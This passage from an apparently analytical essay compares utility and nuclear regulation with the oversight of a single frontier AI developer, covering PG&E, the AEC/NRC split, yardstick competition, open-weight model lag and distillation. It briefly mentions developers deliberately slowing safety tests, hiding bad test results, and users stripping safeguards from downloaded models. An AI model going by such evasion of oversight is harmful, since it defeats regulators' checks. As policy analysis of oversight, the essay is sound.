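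NTSB chairman Deborah Hersman said PG&E had "exploited weaknesses in a lax system of oversight" and that regulators had placed "a blind trust" in the companies they oversaw, according to NBC San Diego's *NTSB Faults PG&E for San Bruno*.

Money was part of the explanation. An audit for the state found that PG&E's gas transmission business had earned more than its authorized profit for years, while the company spent less on maintaining and improving its pipelines than regulators had allowed for in its prices. Racing can't explain this, because PG&E had no rivals. The company could keep what it saved between price reviews, which was reason enough to underspend. A single AI developer would have the same reason to spend less on safety than it had promised.

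PG&E also had a closer relationship with its regulator than the public knew. Emails the company disclosed in 2014 showed its executives privately lobbying commission officials about which judge should hear a case on its gas prices. PG&E dismissed three of the executives. The emails are good evidence that the company tried to influence the commission, but they don't show that it got the commission to neglect pipeline inspections, and the exemption for old pipes was by then more than fifty years old. Capture may have contributed to the San Bruno disaster, but the regulator's trust in what it was told is enough to explain it.

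Several competing gas companies might have skimped on safety as much as PG&E did, or more. But the CPUC, like the FCC with Bell, dealt with the same dominant company for decades and still didn't look at it closely enough.

The CPUC then opened an inquiry to decide on fines "and other remedies" for violations it had failed to notice. In 2015 it imposed penalties of $1.6 billion, more than half of which shareholders had to spend on making the gas system safer. In 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of five violations of pipeline safety law and of obstructing the NTSB's investigation. The judge fined the company $3 million, the most the law allowed, and put it on probation for five years. Prosecutors charged no individual employee.

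### The Camp Fire and the six steps

PG&E was still on probation in November 2018, when a worn metal hook broke on one of its old electricity transmission lines and started the Camp Fire. The fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. In 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire.

By then PG&E had already filed for bankruptcy, in 2019, because several catastrophic fires had left it facing claims it could not pay. California law can hold a utility liable for damage from a fire its equipment starts even if the company wasn't careless. PG&E came out of bankruptcy in 2020 with the CPUC's approval. One condition was a new six-step enforcement process, which CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E* describes as a supplement to the commission's existing powers.

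At Step 1, PG&E must report more often and carry out a plan to correct whatever it has done wrong. If it doesn't, the CPUC can move it to a higher step. At Step 3, the CPUC may appoint an independent monitor. PG&E can also reach this step by losing its safety certificate, a yearly approval of its wildfire precautions. The last four steps bring increasing control over how the company operates, and at Step 6 it could lose the right to run an electric utility in California.

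The process was first tested within months, in November 2020, when the commission's president, Marybel Batjer, wrote to PG&E about "a pattern of vegetation and asset management deficiencies", according to Utility Dive (2020). Vegetation management mostly means cutting back trees that could touch a power line. Her staff had found more defects in this work, and a higher rate of them, at PG&E than at the state's other utilities.

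In 2021 the CPUC placed PG&E in Step 1 of its enhanced oversight process because the company had made "insufficient progress" on its most dangerous lines, according to Lake County News' *CPUC places PG&E into enhanced oversight process due to ‘insufficient’ progress*. PG&E had been trimming trees but had not prioritized the places with the highest fire risk. A regulator that counted only miles of line cleared could have found its work satisfactory. The CPUC required a plan that ranked the work by risk and said its staff would check on the ground that crews were following it. It later released PG&E from the process without going beyond Step 1.

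The commission was less strict about the safety certificate. On the day it voted for Step 1, it dropped a proposal to ratify the certificate PG&E had received in January and left an earlier certification in place. Utility Dive reported that customer advocates objected because, without a vote, they had no decision to challenge in court. Losing the certificate would have triggered Step 3, so the commission's handling of it affected how far PG&E could move up the steps. Penalties that look automatic on paper can still depend on whether a regulator is willing to make an awkward finding.

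Batjer's letter also points to the value of comparing companies, which a regulator with only one frontier AI developer could not do. The commission knew that PG&E's tree work was unusually bad because California has other large electric utilities, each with its own territory. An AI regulator could still compare each of the developer's models with the one before, but that is a weaker check. PG&E had the same faults in 2010 as in 1981, so comparing it with its own past would not have revealed much.

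### Who pays when a monopoly is punished?

A fine deters a company only if the company expects to lose more by breaking the rule than it gains. Call the gain G, the probability of getting caught q, the fine F, and the share of the fine that ends up on customers' bills s. The fine works if

q × F × (1 − s) > G.

Suppose a utility saves $50 million by skipping inspections and has a 5% chance of getting caught, usually after an explosion. To make skipping them unprofitable, the fine must be more than $1 billion. If the utility eventually passes half of the fine on to customers, the fine must be more than $2 billion. If the utility can't pay that much and stay in business, no fine it can pay will be large enough.

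Regulators don't usually let a utility add a fine to its prices, but s can still be above zero because customers can pay indirectly. A heavy fine makes the company a riskier borrower, so lenders charge it more interest, and interest is one of the costs that a utility's prices cover. If PG&E had to pay one percentage point more on $10 billion of debt, customers could face an extra $100 million a year. They couldn't avoid it by switching companies, because no other company owns wires to their homes.

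Small fines avoid this problem but barely affect the company's finances. In July 2026 the CPUC was considering a $22 million settlement over the 2022 Mosquito Fire in Placer County, according to CBS News' *CPUC considers penalizing PG&E $22 million for Mosquito Fire in Placer County*. That is less than 0.2% of the $13.4 billion PG&E planned at the time to invest in 2027.

Liability for fire damage is a much heavier sanction, and California has had to soften it to keep its utilities solvent. A state wildfire fund, financed by both customers and shareholders, helps them pay claims. It held roughly $21 billion until 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that added $18 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). The fund makes fire victims more likely to be paid, but it also means a utility bears less of the cost of a fire it causes.

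Utilities thought the remaining liability was too heavy and asked the legislature to reduce it in 2026. Lawmakers instead drafted a bill that mostly protected fire victims, then dropped it. PG&E's share price fell sharply. S&P Global reported that on September 2 the company cut its planned investment for 2027 by $2 billion, to $11.4 billion, and announced a review of its strategy. Its chief executive, Patti Poppe, blamed the cost of borrowing under California's liability rules, according to KTVU's *PGE to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse* (2026). PG&E promised to keep its critical safety programs but warned of delays in connecting new homes, renewable energy projects and data centers, according to a news story republished by Consumer Watchdog (2026).

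Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, regarded this as a threat and asked the CPUC to make PG&E explain why it would not spend money it already had permission to spend (Court, 2026, *Watchdog Calls On CA Utility Commission For Order To Show Cause*). In October Poppe said the legislature's inaction would become "increasingly expensive for our customers" (DiGangi, 2026, *PG&E needs wildfire policy reform to manage tail risk, CEO says*).

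Poppe may well be right about the borrowing costs. Six years after leaving bankruptcy, PG&E still had not regained an investment-grade credit rating, and the ratings agency Fitch lowered its outlook for the company in September. Whether she was making a threat or stating a fact, lawmakers had to choose between keeping the liability, which might make customers wait longer and pay more for a connection, and reducing it, which would give the company less to fear from starting a fire. A competitive supplier can't put a government in this position so easily, because its customers can go elsewhere.

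The main worry about sanctions against a single AI developer is that an order to shut down one of its models would also hurt the hospitals, banks and armed forces that might rely on it. If there were several labs, a regulator could suspend one and leave its customers with alternatives, though switching might be slow and the other labs might lack the capacity to take everyone at once.

PG&E's bankruptcy shows that a government can in principle punish the owners and replace the managers of an essential company without interrupting the service. PG&E kept supplying gas and electricity while the courts reorganized it, because its power lines and workers didn't depend on who owned its shares. But fire victims received about half of their settlement in PG&E shares, so anything that hurt the share price could also reduce their compensation.

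A government that wanted to credibly threaten an AI monopoly with a takeover would need to prepare in advance, with a legal procedure for taking control and people able to run the systems. Step 6 of California's enforcement process for PG&E lets the state revoke the company's license. The state has never used it, so nobody knows how well another operator could take over.

### What changed PG&E's conduct

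The large general penalties have a disappointing record. The $1.6 billion penalty and the criminal conviction after San Bruno did not prevent the Camp Fire. Most of the remedies concerned gas pipelines, and the next disaster came from the electricity business. When PG&E's five-year probation ended, the federal judge who had supervised it said the attempt to reform the company had failed.

Narrower orders seem to have worked better. After San Bruno, the CPUC ended the exemption for old pipelines and ordered gas companies across the state to test or replace them. An inspector can confirm that a company has tested a particular pipe, and the test measures something closely related to the danger. Similarly, the Step 1 plan specified which trees PG&E had to cut first, and the commission's staff checked on site.

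It is hard to say how much safer PG&E has become, or why. Since 2018 it has had new managers, new laws, a bankruptcy and several sets of inspectors, and the number of fires in any year also depends on the weather. In 2021 PG&E announced a plan to bury 10,000 miles of power lines, which should prevent many fires. But a utility earns a return on capital investments such as buried lines, so PG&E might have chosen them over cheaper precautions even without the threat of punishment.

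The measures with the best record did not depend on PG&E's monopoly. The order to test old pipelines applied to other gas companies too, and the commission recognized how poor PG&E's tree work was by comparing it with other utilities' work. A regulator of several AI labs could also order tests and compare companies, if it knew what to test for.

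## Nuclear power: safety before and after competition

American nuclear power began as a government monopoly, passed to regulated local monopolies, and in the late 1990s became partly a competitive business. Its early history is mainly relevant to the test of independence, because one agency both promoted reactors and judged their safety. The later sale of reactors to companies that sold power in competitive markets is relevant to the tests of incentive and visibility.

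### An agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a near-total monopoly over nuclear technology and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to manage it. The law was mostly about weapons and secrecy, and private companies could not build or run reactors until Congress allowed it in 1954. By then, officials had begun to worry about the Soviet Union, and one AEC commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race". The AEC felt pressure to hurry even though it had no competitor at home.

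The 1954 law gave the AEC three tasks: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, concludes that these tasks proved incompatible inside one agency. Promotion usually felt more urgent because companies hesitated to invest and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy kept threatening to make the AEC build power plants itself. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby said the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill the industry at birth.

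The conflict became public in 1956. That January, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, and engineers knew much less about this design than about the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported privately that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there "without public hazard".

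In June, while the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on August 8. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the experts' doubts. The Joint Committee asked for the experts' report, but the AEC would hand it over only if members kept it confidential, and it refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. On August 2, six days before the ceremony, the commissioners voted three to one to approve construction. Harold Vance, who voted with the majority, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily grant a permit so early, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

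The AEC could defend its decision because the company had promised tests to answer the experts' questions and still needed a second license to run the reactor. But refusing that license would be much harder after the utilities had spent years and millions of dollars on the plant. The utilities didn't need to capture the AEC to get this decision, because Congress had already given the agency the same goal as the industry. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes the utilities, the AEC and the Joint Committee as a closed triangle.

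Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the AEC to publish its outside experts' reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor. The Joint Committee's staff also considered a separate safety agency but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit qualified people.

### The cooling tests and the split

By the late 1960s companies were ordering reactors so large that the AEC could no longer count on the containment building to hold a melted core. Safety therefore depended more on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks. The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho to study such accidents, but the project ran years late, partly because the agency moved money from safety research to the fast breeder reactor.

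In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency cooling water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests didn't prove that a real reactor's emergency cooling would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. At the time, utilities wanted faster licensing, and the AEC was asking President Nixon to support the breeder program. A government AI project that judged the safety of its own models would face the same temptation to hide bad test results that threatened its schedule.

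The news came out anyway. The AEC held 135 days of hearings on emergency cooling, at which its own experts disagreed in public, and critics said its two roles made it a fox guarding a henhouse. The energy crisis of 1973–74 then gave supporters of nuclear power a reason to want the agency split too, since Nixon hoped that a separate agency would license plants faster. President Ford signed the law splitting the AEC on October 11, 1974 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and another new agency took over development.

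Walker and Wellock think the NRC's safety judgments were harder to override than those of the AEC's regulatory staff. Some evidence also suggests that careful licensing is worth the delay. *Uranium Triangle* finds that reactors with longer operating-license reviews later reported fewer safety events, after controls for many other differences. This is only a correlation, and long reviews may have coincided with improvements that the controls miss.

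### Inspectors from other companies

A separate regulator did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, but about 144,000 people left their homes over five days.

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year to inspect one another. An INPO team, which includes experienced staff from other companies, visits a plant, compares its work with the industry's best practice and gives it a rating. INPO keeps the ratings confidential, so people at the plant have less reason to hide problems, but the public can't see which plants are doing badly.

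At a yearly conference, INPO shows chief executives a ranking of their companies from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Because their peers see the ranking too, even executives who never look at maintenance logs will notice if their company comes last.

A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premium, though probably not by enough to matter much on its own. When private liability insurance cost an average of about $800,000 a year per reactor, insurers could lower the premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30% based on the plant's safety record. The gap between the best and worst plants was therefore at most $400,000 a year, less than a large reactor can earn in a day.

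In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book on the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, Rees calls the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The title refers to executives' belief that an accident at any plant would hurt every company that owned one. A presidential commission on Three Mile Island had called for reforms, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* sorts into four themes taken from Rees. The themes include more management involvement and more learning from experience.

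Nuclear utilities could share safety information more easily because they weren't competing for customers. Each sold electricity in its own territory, so a company that told the others how a pump had failed lost no sales, and it gained if the warning prevented an accident elsewhere. By contrast, an AI lab that explains how it fixed a safety problem may help a rival improve its product.

The NRC's enforcement powers also backed up INPO's advice. INPO can embarrass a company, but it cannot fine one or close a plant. The NRC can do both, so an executive who ignored INPO's advice risked having to deal with the government. The arrangement is therefore weak evidence that self-regulation works without a regulator, and no federal safety statute backs the White House accord that AI labs signed in September 2026.

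### What happened when owners sold their reactors

Utilities owned every American power reactor at the end of 1998. Between 1999 and 2007 they sold 48 of the 103 to independent companies, which competed to sell electricity at market prices. Most of the others stayed under rate-of-return regulation. For the reactors that were sold, this removed price control, one part of the regulated monopoly, but the NRC continued to regulate safety at all 103.

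Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Whether neglect saves money depends on how much the owner loses in a shutdown. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour and spends $7 of that on fuel. It earns $53 on each of the 24,000 megawatt-hours it produces a day, or about $1.27 million. If its owner skips $2 million of maintenance and this adds five percentage points to the chance of a 60-day shutdown, the expected loss is 5% of $76 million, or $3.8 million. That is more than the $2 million saved, so an owner trying to save money would do the maintenance.

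Now suppose a utility under rate-of-return regulation owns the same reactor. During a shutdown it must buy replacement power, but the state commission lets it recover 90% of the extra cost from customers. Its expected loss is only $380,000, so it gains by skipping the maintenance. The same calculation applies to a fine that a utility can pass on to its customers.

The new owners did keep their reactors running more. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, studied all 103 reactors and found that deregulation and the consolidation that came with it were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mainly because shutdowns were shorter. An earlier version, Davis and Wolfram (2011), valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011) gives the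 improvement as 10 percentage points, which fits better with the extra output of more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

Some of the improvement may have come from more experienced operators rather than from competition. Most utilities had owned only one or two reactors, but after the sales the three largest companies controlled more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity.

More running time could have meant more accidents. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at those that were not. For example, if unplanned shutdowns fell by 0.4 a year at the sold reactors and by 0.3 at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be a fall of 0.1 a year. This comparison removes any trend that affected all reactors equally, such as better equipment or a stricter NRC.

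In a summary of the work, Hausman (2014) reports that the sold reactors improved on four measures: unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction ("initiating events"), fires, the more serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe event can close a plant for a long time, which costs the owner more when it sells electricity at market prices.

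A later replication weakens the claim that competition made reactors safer, though it doesn't suggest that competition made them more dangerous. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to these criticisms.

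Neither study could detect a change in the risk of a catastrophe. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident a year and competition doubled it, the 48 sold reactors would have an expected 0.1 major accidents over ten years instead of 0.05. The most likely number would be zero in both cases. So researchers have to hope that the risk of a major accident rises and falls with the number of small problems.

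Owners also have too little market incentive to prevent the worst accidents, because they wouldn't pay for all the damage. In 1957 Congress provided $500 million of government cover for each reactor on top of the $60 million available from private insurers, because companies were unwilling to go ahead without it. Hausman regards this kind of limited liability as a clear reason for strict safety regulation. The favorable result depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and it might not hold under weaker rules.

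It might also fail at a plant that is close to shutting for good. In the example above, if the price of electricity fell to $15, the reactor would earn only $192,000 a day. The expected loss from skipping maintenance would be about $580,000, well below the $2 million saved. An AI lab running out of money could be in a similar position.

The main limit of this evidence for frontier AI is that the reactor owners competed but weren't in a race. They all sold the same product, and none could win the market by being first. A reactor that closed for two months of repairs lost two months of electricity sales and then carried on as before. In Gan's race model, when the danger is high, most of the pressure on labs comes from the prize for commercial leadership, which electricity generation didn't have. The reactor sales are therefore good evidence that price regulation isn't necessary for safety,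 but weak evidence about whether AI labs would cut corners to stay ahead.

### Learning from comparison

The NRC could compare companies, as California's utility commission could when it judged PG&E's tree work, and it had dozens of reactors under many owners to draw on. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) explains how a regulator can use such comparisons to control costs. Under ordinary rate regulation, a company that cuts its costs eventually has to cut its prices too, so it gains little. Under Shleifer's scheme, the regulator instead bases each company's price on the costs of similar companies.

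Suppose five similar utilities produce electricity at $49, $50, $51, $52 and $60 per megawatt-hour. A regulator that looked only at the fifth might accept $60 as the unavoidable cost. Under yardstick competition, the fifth can charge only the average cost of the other four, $50.50, so it loses $9.50 on every megawatt-hour until it cuts its costs. If it cuts its cost by $1, its price stays the same and it keeps the whole dollar. In Shleifer's model, every company then makes all the cost reductions that are worth making. The method also works for companies that differ, if the regulator can observe and allow for the differences.

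Safety comparisons follow the same logic, although luck matters more. Suppose a typical reactor has one unplanned shutdown a year and these events happen at random. About 8% of typical reactors, or eight out of 103, will then have three or more in a given year, so one bad year proves little. But a typical reactor has only about a 0.4% chance of nine or more in three years, so an inspector who saw that record would have good reason to suspect the management. The inspector needs the other reactors' records to know that one shutdown a year is typical.

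Comparing companies also makes it harder for one of them to underperform on purpose. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* discusses the ratchet effect, in which a company that reveals low costs can expect stricter demands later. A lone AI developer that completed a difficult safety test in two weeks might expect the regulator to require more such tests, so it would have a reason to take two months. If a rival lab finished the same test in two weeks, the regulator would know that it could be done that quickly.

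*A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition* (Sobel, 1999) argues that comparing companies can discourage investment that would make them more efficient. A company may not pay for an improvement if it expects the regulator to use what it learns to take away the gain. Comparison also can't reveal a fault that every company shares. The emergency cooling problem of 1971 concerned water-cooled reactors in general, so ranking plants would not have exposed it. AI labs that use similar training methods could likewise share a dangerous flaw.

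Five labs would also provide far less information than 103 reactors. A regulator could seldom tell from incident counts whether a lab was careless or unlucky. It could still learn which precautions are practical, because if one lab adopted a precaution without falling behind, the others would struggle to call it impractical.

A regulator can sometimes make comparisons within a monopoly. EDF runs all of France's commercial reactors, and the French regulator can compare one plant with another. But a single AI developer would probably build only a few frontier models at a time, under the same managers and with the same methods. The government could order it to set up separate teams that didn't share their work, though this would give up some of the savings a single project is supposed to bring.

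### How AI models differ from reactors

The designs of the reactors sold around 2000 had changed little in decades, and the NRC had a long record of faults to learn from. Frontier AI is more like nuclear power in the 1950s, when the AEC had to judge each application separately because nobody knew enough to write general standards. Experts had to rely mostly on judgment to decide whether a hazard was acceptable, so the agency's enthusiasm for new reactors could more easily influence their decisions. The AEC's failures are therefore a better guide to frontier AI than the reassuring results from the reactor sales.

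An unsafe reactor tends to stop earning money, which is why Hausman expected competition to improve safety. But an AI model that helps criminals or gives them new weapons may keep working for everyone else, so its developer would lose income only if the government restricted the model or customers left.

Finally, a reactor accident happens at one site, even if the radiation spreads. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island did not damage any other plant. An AI model is a set of files that anyone who obtains them can run elsewhere. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites two experts who point out that even nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful model that others can use and improve. The NRC can stop a dangerous reactor from producing power by closing it, but an AI regulator that closed the only licensed developer could still have to find every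 copy of its model.

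## Could one developer be kept the only one?

A regulator enforcing a monopoly over frontier AI could miss a new competitor, a problem that gas and electricity regulators mostly didn't have. A company that wanted to compete with PG&E would have had to dig up streets to lay its own gas pipes, which the regulator would almost certainly have noticed. A new AI lab needs chips, electricity and engineers, but its data center looks much like any other from the outside. How serious this problem is depends partly on whether the market would end up with one developer anyway.

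### The case for a natural monopoly

The law professor Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some uses of machine learning may be natural monopolies, particularly where development is very expensive and network effects are strong, meaning that the product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Narechania and Sitaraman applied this argument to large general-purpose models in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training such a model is expensive, but using it to answer a question is cheap. The first company in the market also uses data from its customers to improve its model, which attracts more customers. They expected only one or a few such models to emerge in some, perhaps many, fields.

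In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) add that one model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, so a company that has paid to train it can enter one industry after another. They also report that spending on computing power for frontier models was roughly tripling every year.

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and answering all the market's questions costs $5 billion, the rough figures that *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses for OpenAI. One company can serve everyone for $6 billion. Two companies that each answer half the questions spend $3.5 billion each, or $7 billion in total. The extra $1 billion pays for the second training run, however the companies divide the customers, so AI would be a natural monopoly at these costs.

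But a market can pass the test and still support several companies. If customers pay $13 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025, eight companies could cover $1 billion each for training and $5 billion in total for producing answers. AI could also fail the test if a company's cost per answer rose as it grew. If a single supplier had to buy expensive electricity and spent $7 billion on producing answers, its total with training would be $8 billion, and two companies would be cheaper.

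Eight companies with identical models would soon lose that revenue, because each would cut its price to win customers until the price barely covered the cost of producing an answer. None could then pay for training. Korinek and Vipra thought the leading labs were already close to this point in 2024. Fierce competition now could therefore leave only a few companies. Goldstein and Salib expect differences between the products to prevent this. Some customers prefer one model's conversational style and another model's code, and may keep paying for both.

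### Fast followers

Goldstein and Salib rely most on fast followers, developers that reproduce frontier abilities some months later at much lower cost. They argue that better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given ability about every eight months, so a $1 billion model costs $500 million to match after eight months and $250 million after 16. They also argue that ability rises slowly with computing power, so a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power is only modestly behind.

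Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics replied that the $5 million leaves out the research that made such a cheap model possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but point out that OpenAI had research costs too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's method.

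They compare AI to a railroad industry in which the price of laying track halves every eight months. A second railroad would still waste money, but less each year. They partly concede that AI meets the formal test for a natural monopoly, but their main claim is that the waste soon becomes too small to matter.

Goldstein and Salib argue that the technology has changed since Narechania wrote about user data. Labs now improve models mainly by reinforcement learning. A lab has the model make many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, then adjusts it to make the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This requires well-designed practice problems, and customers' conversations hardly matter. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) also argues that fears of monopoly through control of data are overstated. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that user data could become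 important again for jobs a computer can't simulate, such as an electrician's. Korinek and Vipra describe artificial training data as a way of replacing data with computing power, which suggests that the change makes data less of a barrier to entry but computing power more of one.

Goldstein and Salib also think some market power is good for innovation. A lab that leads for a few months earns enough to justify its investment, then competitors take those profits away, so it has to innovate again. They believe a protected monopolist under utility regulation would be a disaster, because the government would have to choose which research to pursue, and even experts disagree about what will succeed. They leave safety out of this argument, though they sympathize with people who want to slow AI down for safety reasons.

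The scholars on the other side of the debate don't want a protected monopolist either. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal call for utility-style rules that foster competition, along with publicly owned AI.

### Costs and delays in 2026

Very few newcomers could match what Anthropic plans to spend to stay at the frontier. The company's filing to sell shares to the public shows that it spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That total doesn't separate out the cost of training. Anthropic's planned spending is larger, at up to $567 billion according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), or roughly $800 billion in commitments according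 to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

Following the frontier is still much cheaper than advancing it. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Yet Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 a model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber abilities.

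That model, GLM-5.3, is open-weight, which means its developer has published the numbers that determine how it behaves (its weights) and anyone can download and run it. Several groups have estimated how far such models trail the best closed ones. Britain's AI safety institute made one of the cyber estimates, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 sets of test questions, some public and some private.

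| Measure | Delay of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cyber abilities, August 2026 (Semafor, on the British institute) | 4–7 months |
| Cyber abilities, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Public test questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private test questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

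The private results may be more reliable, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. The delay also isn't shrinking steadily; according to the LessWrong post, it was shortest around January 2025. But every estimate is under a year, which supports Goldstein and Salib.

Narechania and Sitaraman doubted that open models would upset the leading companies, partly because companies release them for their own commercial reasons. That doubt has some support. Meta used to give its Llama models away, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through an online service. However, the strongest open-weight models on the same list come from Chinese companies, which an American monopoly law could not shut down.

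The market could still produce a monopoly if AI begins to speed up AI research. A lab that used its best models internally before anyone could copy them might widen its lead over other labs. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The estimates up to October 2026 don't yet show other labs falling too far behind to catch up.

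A dangerous ability is still dangerous when a developer half a year behind the frontier acquires it, so a monopoly would have to cover more than the frontier. For example, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

Followers would matter even more if the monopoly slowed development, as its supporters want. In Gan's race model, a lone lab takes almost four times as long as three racing labs. If the leader slowed to a quarter of its old speed while a follower seven months behind did not slow down, the follower would gain three quarters of a month every month and catch up in a little over nine months. The follower might slow down too, since followers learn from the leader, but a government could not count on that.

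### Keeping rivals out by law

If the market doesn't produce a monopoly, the government has to create one by law and keep other developers out. It could require a license for any training run above a set amount of computation and grant that license to only one developer. Computation is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The American state laws already use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, though only to decide which developers have safety duties.

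The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to its ability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than seven months later and scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The Grok figure is speculative, but even if it is far off, Kimi K2.5 used much less computation. A rule requiring a license for training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have covered Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, which used about one-seventeenth of that amount.

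The government could lower the threshold as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 4.4 × 10²⁴ after three years to keep covering the same ability. That is around a fifth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Each reduction would bring more companies, and eventually universities, under the ban.

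Chips are easier to control because few companies make them. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-center graphics chips, the kind labs use for AI. A government could require chipmakers to report their customers, or to sell large quantities only to approved buyers. But companies need the same chips to train and run models, so banning sales to everyone except the monopolist would also stop other businesses from offering ordinary AI services. If the government allowed those sales, it would have to check what buyers did with the chips.

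Foreign governments can also build up their own chip supply. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the United States restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China in October 2022. China responded with large state investments, including a $47.5 billion fund, though Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that China still depended on foreign technology. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. The gap might have been smaller without the export controls, but the controls haven't stopped Chinese labs from following.

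The government could easily detect an American company violating a ban on publishing model weights, because publication is public. But the ban would come too late to recall copies that people have already downloaded, and users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, as Semafor notes. Americans could also still download foreign models unless the government blocked them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the frontier within a year, so enforcing a ban on possession would mean searching private computers.

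### Distillation

A follower can also learn directly from the leader by distillation. It sends the leader's stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights.

American labs and officials have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Epoch AI named distillation and talent as possible ways for companies with far less computing power to compete with frontier developers.

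Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. How much it helps Chinese labs is hard to measure, because no one can tell from a model's score how much its developer learned from American models' answers. If Chinese labs depend heavily on distillation, a government could put them considerably further behind by stopping it, but otherwise they would keep following through their own research.

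A monopoly would help in one way against distillers, who train their own models on another model's answers. A company that OpenAI blocks today can try Anthropic or Google, whereas a single developer could watch for suspicious customers across the whole market. It would still have to tell a distiller from a business that asks a lot of questions, and a distiller can spread its questions over many accounts. The surest protection is to sell access to fewer people, but that would also deny the model to many who could use it safely.

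### Watching the excluded labs

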